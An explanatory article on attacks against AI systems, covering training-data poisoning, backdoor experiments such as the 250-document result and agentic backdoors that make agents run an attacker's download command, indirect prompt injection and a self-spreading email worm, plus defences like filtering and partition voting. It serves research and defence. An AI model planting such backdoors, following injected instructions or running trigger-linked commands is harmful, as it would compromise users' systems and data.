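# Threats to AI systems from corrupted training data, AI-driven malware and automated attackers

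## How AI systems learn from data and where attackers can reach them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text or computer code get their behaviour from a training program that derives it from a very large collection of examples, not from rules their developers spell out. This gives them a weakness beyond those of ordinary software, because a person who can slip examples into the collection can change what the finished system does without touching its code. Researchers call this data poisoning. Attackers have more openings after training, since a system in use reads web pages, files and messages written by strangers, and many systems can also run commands. Attackers have also begun to build language models into their own tools.

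*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Researchers fed fake suspicious traffic to a program that was learning to recognise self-copying malicious software, which misled it about what to look for. Training datasets have since grown enormously, and most of their text now comes from the open web.

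### Training

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The output depends on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. Training starts from parameters that predict badly. A program runs some examples through the model, measures how wrong each prediction was, shifts every parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the error, and moves on to the next batch. The quantity it drives down is the average error over the dataset:

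$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_i$ for one of the $n$ examples, and $\ell$ for the error on that example. An example planted by an attacker enters the sum just as a legitimate one does.

The simplest kind of model has one parameter. Fitted to $n$ temperature readings by minimizing the average squared error, that parameter equals their mean. If one reading is off by $e$, the mean moves by $e/n$. For example, if 100 readings are all 20 degrees, changing one to 120 raises the mean to 21. With 10,000 readings, the same change raises it only to 20.01. To raise the larger set's mean by one degree, an attacker needs 100 such false entries, so the required share of bad data is 1% however large the set is.

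Researchers used to assume that language models behaved in roughly this way, but a language model does not return one number for everything. Suppose the temperature program keeps a separate mean for each weather station, and the attacker sends five false readings from a station that nobody else has reported on. The 10,000 honest readings have no effect on that station's mean. Similarly, honest documents contain hardly any information about what should follow a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text. The comparison is loose because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for every input, and only experiments can show how many examples an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that about 250 documents were enough for every model size tested.

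Developers train language models in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the web. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Newer pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes such a sequence for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

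Olmo 3 is a good running example because its developer has published so much about its data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists its training stages as 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for an intermediate stage and 45 billion for post-training. Post-training data is less than 1% of the total. A million planted tokens would make up about 130 times as large a share of the post-training data as of the pretraining data.

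### Kinds of poisoning and how researchers measure them

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a system worse overall. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers created "spam" full of words from legitimate email, and the filter that learned from it began to block legitimate email too. Label flipping is a simpler method in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. To do general damage this way, an attacker may need to corrupt a large share of the data, and routine accuracy tests reveal the damage.

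Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers to particular inputs, such as questions about one company, without affecting its overall performance. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The first backdoor poisoning attack, from 2017, worked on image classifiers. Researchers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled them, and the classifier then put any picture with the patch into the category they had chosen. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts backdoors with label flipping because a backdoored model keeps its normal accuracy on clean inputs, so routine tests miss it.

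A trigger in text can be a fixed word, a grammatical construction or a style of writing. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and describes triggers of the latter two kinds. A reader could see a sentence containing one and notice nothing odd. After the attacker has planted the behaviour in training, somebody usually has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. An attacker can avoid this step by choosing something that users type anyway, such as a politician's name, though the backdoor is then hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning.

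Two measures recur in this research. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned:

$$\text{poisoning rate}=\frac{\text{poisoned training examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

If an attacker gets 500 documents into a corpus of one million, the poisoning rate is 0.05%. In a corpus of 100 million, the same 500 documents take the same work to plant, but the rate is 0.0005%. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the planted behaviour occurs. If testers give the trained model 200 prompts that contain the trigger and 150 of the answers show the planted behaviour, the success rate is 75%. Testers also need to run 200 prompts without the trigger. If 140 of those go wrong as well, the attacker has broken the model but built only a weak backdoor, because the trigger makes little difference.

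Some papers calculate the poisoning rate by tokens and others by documents, and the two rates can differ a good deal when the planted documents are unusually long or short. An attack that succeeds 75% of the time also poses a very different danger if it produces gibberish than if it runs a harmful command. Fendley and colleagues add a measure they call persistence, the success rate after the model has been altered, for example by further training on clean data.

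### From web page to working agent

Crawlers collect web pages, software strips out the menus and page code, and filters discard whatever looks like junk. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed planted comments through this process, using the filters that shaped Olmo 3's corpus. They simulated the attack by swapping their text into archived pages instead of posting it on live sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the inserted comments survived when the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Planted comments therefore made it through on about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice the share of documents in the corpus that come from Wikipedia.

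At that rate, an attacker who wants 100 planted documents in the corpus must try about 75,000 pages. That is impractical by hand but feasible for a bot, a program that acts on the internet automatically, with or without AI. The estimate somewhat understates the work, because it counts every page with comments as open, and some sites require an account or have moderators. Other routes fail completely. For example, text in automated advertisements never reached the corpus, because the crawler's plain text leaves it out. Vassilev and colleagues mention a more selective method. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain and replace its content.

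Even when attackers corrupt the training corpus, post-training on clean data can remove much of the effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models picked up the preference, but clean post-training weakened it. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%.

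Attackers have a harder time reaching post-training data, but each example they plant there has more effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that an outsider can publish web text, whereas poisoning the later stages requires access to some part of the training or deployment process. That access can be modest, since developers often gather examples through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such contributions are hard to vet. The collection behind Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning holds about 2.15 million examples, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), far more than a small team could read. In one experiment that Fendley and colleagues review, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to bias a model, even on questions outside the planted set.

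After training, the model is a set of files. Olmo 3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. A company that wants a coding assistant might download the original or a version that a third party has adapted and uploaded. An attacker who publishes a tampered version controls the parameters directly, so the attack doesn't depend on crawlers collecting poisoned data and filters missing it. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and cite research in which backdoors planted this way survived fine-tuning by the people who downloaded the model.

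Suppose the company now connects its copy to a command line and a browser. This makes it an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. A surrounding program prompts the model, carries out the action the model selects, and puts the result into the next prompt. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any file or page the agent has opened as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands.

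In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. They also use the term for users' attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and they call the hidden-text version indirect prompt injection. In the indirect version, a third party plants the text, and the user is often the one harmed. Unlike poisoning, prompt injection does not change the model's parameters. Removing the document that contains the instructions usually ends the attack, unless the agent has copied them into a memory it consults in later sessions.

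Some injections could spread on their own, as worms do. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer, and a worm is malware that copies itself from one system to the next. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs an AI email assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. Such a worm could spread without any program code if each assistant that received the message followed its instructions.

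Agents also depend on configuration files. These list the tools an agent may use and its standing instructions, and in some products they include commands to run at start-up. The surrounding program may run a start-up command before the model has read anything, whereas an injected sentence on a web page works only if the model follows it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list modifying an agent's configuration among the techniques added that September.

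Finally, the model runs on a server, which can be broken into like any other, through a stolen password, an unpatched program or a connection left open to the internet. An intruder may be able to read users' conversations or replace the model. Others use the model at the owner's expense, which is called LLMjacking, after "large language model". Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, which is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, but an owner still has to guard against them.

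### Roles and evidence

At every point along this route, AI is the target. AI can also be the weapon. For example, malware can send requests to a language model and run the commands it returns, even if the infected computer has no AI of its own. Sometimes AI is both, as when an attacker's agent breaks into a server to take over the model there, or a worm hijacks a coding assistant and uses it to spread. These threats need different defences. Cleaner training data, for instance, would not stop malware that uses an uncorrupted model. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 makes a similar division. It treats securing AI systems separately from thwarting AI-enabled attacks, and also covers the use of AI in defence.

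The evidence for these attacks varies just as much. An experiment can establish cause and effect, but under conditions the researchers chose. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure. A captured tool may be a malware sample that a security company obtained, or a program caught by a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers and record what they do. It proves that somebody built the tool, but not that the tool ever worked on a real target. An incident with victims proves that the attack worked, but the technical account is often less detailed than a laboratory's because investigators arrive late and companies publish selectively.

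MITRE grades the techniques in ATLAS on a comparable scale, and users can now filter the catalogue by grade, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a staged attack or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A captured tool with no known victim is hard to place on this scale. It shows hostile intent more clearly than any experiment, but it can be weaker evidence of danger because nobody may have checked whether it works.

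## The experiment that planted a backdoor with 250 documents

Before October 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of it. In a 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, the share was 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the largest models would take the most work to attack. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to slip onto the web unnoticed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead kept the number of poisoned documents constant while the clean data grew, and the attack worked about equally well throughout.

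### Seventy-two models

The team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The smallest learned from 12 billion tokens and the largest from 260 billion. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to vary the amount of data while keeping the model size fixed. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random starting points.

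Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern produces gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise writes normally. An attacker might put such a phrase on certain websites to make models useless for reading them. The researchers chose this behaviour largely because they could measure it right after pretraining. To test whether a trigger makes a model write insecure code, they would first have had to train the model to write code for users.

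Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a stretch of text is according to a model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model assigned to token $t$. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was visibly degraded.

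The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200. The last column below comes from charts Anthropic published of the runs with 250 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
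| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400 to 500 |

The shares are calculated from the documents' average length of 1,680 tokens. (That is longer than the recipe would suggest, perhaps because random text drawn from one tokenizer's vocabulary breaks into more pieces under another.) At that length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. That is about one poisoned document per billion tokens. If success had depended on the poisoning rate, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest model's rate, and about 155,000 to match the 0.1% rate of the earlier experiment.

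The researchers tried only three amounts of poisoned documents, so 250 is not itself a threshold. Anthropic's charts show that the gibberish began after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and after 150 to 250 in the smallest, so the larger models needed fewer, if anything.

### Why the number could matter more than the share

Hardly any clean text contains the trigger, so hardly any of it contradicts the poison. Suppose $n_p$ poisoned documents contain the phrase followed by gibberish, and $n_c$ clean documents contain it followed by ordinary text. A model that has fitted its data well should expect gibberish after the phrase with a probability of about

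$$\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}$$

Documents that never mention the phrase do not count in this fraction. For an invented phrase, $n_c$ is close to zero, so the fraction stays near one however large the corpus becomes. But if the phrase were common enough to appear in one of every 100,000 clean documents, a corpus of 10 million documents would hold 100 clean examples, and 250 poisoned ones would make up 71% of all occurrences. In a corpus of 200 million, the same 250 would make up 11%. An attacker who wants a common phrase as the trigger would therefore need to poison a share of the data rather than a fixed number of documents.

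This reasoning covers only where training should end up. Souly and colleagues have a separate hypothesis about how many examples it takes to get there. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive parameter adjustments on batches that include poison. Fifty poisoned documents in one batch produce a single adjustment, while fifty spread over fifty batches produce fifty, each building on the last. In their experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed more into each batch, which supports the hypothesis. They leave it for others to test, and expect it to matter little in practice because poisoned documents scattered across the web would rarely land in the same batch.

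It is also possible that two effects cancel, since larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they train on. The runs with half and double the data help test this because they keep model size fixed. In those runs, the gibberish began after a similar number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. That is decent evidence that the number itself matters, though these runs cover a fourfold range of clean data and the headline result covers a twentyfold one.

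A theoretical paper from September 2026, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, supports part of the finding. Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved a very small model, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, to find how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned fraction $\pi$ of one class shrinks. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also develop a detector for the trigger, the strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the trigger needs to be about three times as strong. In the 2025 experiment, the poisoning rate fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models. By the second formula, the trigger would need to be about twice as strong for the largest model, but Souly and colleagues used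 the same phrase throughout. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, so the mismatch may mean little, but the theory doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays strictly constant.

### Other behaviours and later training

Gibberish is easy to plant because the model only has to stop predicting sensibly, so Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Training from scratch would have cost too much, so they resumed training Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies at many stages. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed.

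The researchers also took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each one on only poisoned examples for a few batches. Four batches were enough for a high success rate in every copy, although the last had learned from four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, sixteen times the 250 in the main result. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the behaviours differ and concentrating poisoned examples in a few batches wastes some of them. But the 250 figure clearly comes from one behaviour and one way of training.

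Fine-tuning produced similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the total from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By this formula, an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold.

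Training settings made a larger difference. With 1,000 examples in total, making each parameter adjustment 16 times as large cut the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 90 to 20. An outside attacker would not normally know this setting, let alone control it.

Most of these backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data alone. In Pythia, the success rate started near 100% and declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no rule from them. In Llama, poison at the start of fine-tuning followed by 100,000 clean examples left almost no backdoor. Clean training can also help the attacker. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German on phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed these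 errors while the real trigger still worked, so a tester trying suspicious phrases would have had fewer signs of the backdoor to notice.

In a small post-training test, the researchers weakened the backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was speaking German and trained directly against it, while a developer would not know what to train against. The command-running backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived ordinary clean post-training.

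### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 23 times as large. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents as long as those in the experiment would make up 0.000007% of the tokens, a far smaller share than Souly and colleagues tested. Commercial developers' largest models are bigger still. Anthropic says in its account of the experiment that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

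The researchers also placed their documents directly in the training data. An outsider would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, at the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for web comments. Their test comments were short questions and answers in plain English, and comments with hundreds of random tokens would probably survive less often. Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always the attacker's main problem, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

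At least one poisoning attack depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer thousands of general questions briefly. They deleted every answer with a recognisable reference to the subject, but other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to name it as their favourite. Training sets with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had the same effect as those with 4,000 among 10,000.

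The two findings are consistent if the poison's effect depends on how much clean data contradicts it. This version of Phantom Transfer has no trigger, so the planted preference is supposed to show up everywhere, and every clean answer to an ordinary question contradicts it. Almost no clean data contradicts a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger.

General damage to a model depends on the share as well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

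$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ vary with the model's size and the stage of training. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything still has to corrupt a noticeable part of its data. The cheap attack is the narrow one.

### Cleaning the data

The most direct defence is to remove the poisoned documents before training, but this is harder when so few are enough to plant a backdoor. If 100 documents are harmless and 250 are not, as in the experiment, a filter that catches 60% is good enough against an attacker who plants 250, but it must catch 99% if the attacker plants 10,000. A filter can also reject clean text by mistake. If it wrongly rejects 1% of a corpus of 200 million documents, it throws away two million of them to find a few hundred.

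The filters that developers use today were built to remove junk, so they can miss poisoned text that is well written. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran the data from three published backdoor attacks through public filtering pipelines. In each case, the pass rates for poisoned examples and clean versions of the same text differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. One attack inserted a rare word into film reviews. A perplexity filter lowered the pass rate for these reviews by 3.4 points, but the three text pipelines contain no such filter and passed the poisoned reviews as readily as the clean ones. None of the three attacks used long runs of random tokens like those in Souly and colleagues' documents, which a perplexity filter should catch fairly easily. An attacker who wants to get past a filter would choose a behaviour that can be taught in readable text.

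Draganov and colleagues tested filtering under conditions that strongly favoured the defender. They told a language model exactly how their attack worked and which subject it promoted, then had it judge the answers one by one. It flagged less than 6% of them. In a conventional attack with an inserted trigger word, a simpler version of the same judge had caught every example, as had a filter that looks for unusual word frequencies. Filtering made little difference to the finished models. When the researchers removed a random tenth of the data as a control, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of test questions. The figure was 56% after the informed judge had filtered the data, and 44% after another model had paraphrased every answer. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, which no outside attacker could expect to achieve.

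Deduplication removes repeated text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a typical three-stage procedure that deletes exact copies, then near-identical documents, then passages that recur across documents. This would stop an attacker who posts one text 250 times, but the documents in the 2025 experiment shared only a short phrase. Each began with a different extract and ended in different random tokens. When Graf and colleagues followed planted comments through Olmo 3's filters, the deduplication step they included did not change how many survived.

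Rewriting worked better. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' test, this eliminated poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, since a sensible paraphrase leaves both out. But it preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, because a paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of the original.

A developer can also keep provenance records, which list where each document came from and when. Graf and colleagues propose, but have not tested, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot additions. Provenance records would be most useful after a developer finds a poisoned document, because the developer could then look up everything else from the same source. The records don't show which pages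 on a site are dishonest, and deleting documents after the model has finished training does not undo what it learned from them.

### Voting among separately trained models

Partition voting doesn't require the developer to recognise poisoned documents. A fixed rule assigns each document to one of, say, 1,000 parts, using only the document's own text. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and all 1,000 models vote on every answer.

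A poisoned document lands in one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. The worst that model can do is to move its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$, then after $r$ poisoned documents the gap is at least

$$(a-r)-(b+r)=a-b-2r$$

Suppose the models vote 600 to 300, with the other 100 votes scattered. Each poisoned document can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so with 149 of them the winner still leads by at least two. With 150 the worst case is a tie at 450, so the guarantee covers 150 documents only if ties go to the original winner. Moving a scattered vote to the runner-up helps the attacker less, because it narrows the gap by one instead of two. The guarantee holds for any poison and any trigger, known or unknown. To withstand 250 documents, the winner would need a lead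 of more than 500 votes.

Splitting the training data into 1,000 parts and training a separate model on each is impractical for large language models. A thousandth of 260 billion tokens is 260 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 13 million parameters. The smallest model in the 2025 experiment was 46 times that size. A developer could instead train a full-sized model on each part, but each would have too little data, and every answer would require running all 1,000 models.

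Voting also works less well for free text than for questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether an email is spam. A chatbot's reply consists of hundreds of tokens, and at many of them several words would do equally well, so the vote splits and the lead shrinks. The guarantee covers the whole reply only if the lead is large enough at every token. Partitioning only the fine-tuning data is more realistic. Splitting Olmo 3's 2.15 million supervised examples among 1,000 models would give each one 2,150 to learn from, all starting from the same pretrained model. But if that model already contained a backdoor, all 1,000 copies could inherit it, in which case voting would offer no protection.

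### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

The easiest defence would be dilution, which means adding more clean data, but this made almost no difference in the 2025 experiment. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that dilution can make things worse.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture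 answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the first name, and to none of the prompts without it.

The extra training time was not the cause. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many without clean data produced a success rate of at most 4%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mix, the success rate was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and returned to zero when all were.

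Their explanation is easiest to follow in another of their experiments, which uses a small network that reads handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network learned to classify these digits as 7 when they had the patch. Because the patch always appeared with a low digit, nothing in the training data indicated that the patch alone was responsible, and the network classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. The researchers then added 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4 with correct labels. Low digits without the patch were now labelled as themselves, which left the patch as the explanation for the 7s. In this experiment, the clean data made an existing narrow backdoor general, raising the rate on the other digits to 60.5%.

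With the number lists, the two things that always come together are the task and the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the original trait that appears in ordinary conversation is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants measure how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task ($a$) and to the name ($c$). Because the name is a small detail of the input and the task is a large one, $c$ is much bigger than $a$. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

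The experiments broadly agree with the formula. The model stopped producing German when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers. The exception was a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird, each made under the same user's name and answered with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. When the user's name appeared in unrelated questions, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, the share rose to 71.9%. In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples were answers that cheat on a task's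 grading criterion, each given under an instruction that openly asks for cheating. Some developers use such instructions in the hope that the model will tie the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions under that instruction 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%, while under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%.

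Earlier researchers had found that clean data either has no effect on a backdoor or weakens it. In a 2023 study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, poison that made up less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to plant a general backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found a case in which the poison does little without clean data. Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 poisoned lists, however much clean data accompanied them, and more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. The gibberish backdoor of 2025 worked with far sparser poison. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and in nearly all runs they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their results don't show whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

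The finding means that a developer who buys or collects fine-tuning data could test a model trained on one supplier's examples, find nothing, and then create the backdoor by mixing those examples with its own clean data. The test therefore has to use a model trained on the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, removing anything that marks where an example came from, such as a supplier's template or a tag naming the model that wrote it, because any feature found only in the poisoned examples can become the trigger. The developer could still keep provenance records outside the text that the model learns from.

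## Backdoors that make an agent run an attacker's commands

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because the program around the model executes the commands the model writes, with whatever permissions the user has granted. A backdoored agent could delete files or send passwords to a stranger before anyone has read its output. A chatbot with the gibberish backdoor only gives a useless reply, and a harmful command written by a chatbot does no damage until somebody runs it.

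The planted behaviour can also be as short as a single command line that downloads a script from a server and runs it. If a model has memorised such a line with the address of an attacker's server in it, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what the attack will do, because they can rewrite the script on the server at any time after the model has gone into use.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

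In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported the first backdoor of this kind that an attacker could plant through pretraining data alone. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic or its fellows programme, used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 to train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it from poisoned documents. The hypothetical attacker could add documents to this text but knew nothing about the later training, including the format of the finished agent's instructions.

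The researchers used two kinds of poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. A language model wrote both kinds and varied the topic and style between documents.

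There were also two triggers. One was a string of characters that rarely occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to get it into something the agent reads. The other was any folder path containing a certain company's name. Such paths probably already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to reach the victim's machine. The path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned data.

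Post-training followed Olmo 3's sequence and used only clean data. The models first learned from about 144,000 sample answers, roughly half of them command-line tasks. Next came direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely, and then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests containing a trigger, ran each request 32 times, and searched the output for the attacker's command. The table shows the results for declarations.

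| Parameters | Path trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Path trigger, single try | Rare string, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% therefore means that the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries for that share of requests. In a single try it did so about half the time. The researchers defend the more generous measure on the grounds that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the tries are less independent than it might suggest. If every try had the same chance $p$ of success, the share of requests with at least one success would be

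$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

For the rare string and the largest model, $p$ is 1.8%, which gives an expected share of 44%. The measured share was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of requests. Repeating one request therefore helps this attacker less than getting the trigger into many different requests.

The figures are averages of three training runs, which varied widely. For the path trigger in the middle-sized model, they ranged from 24% to 84%. The increase with model size is still clear. All three sizes were trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, so the increase fits the idea that larger models learn more from each example.

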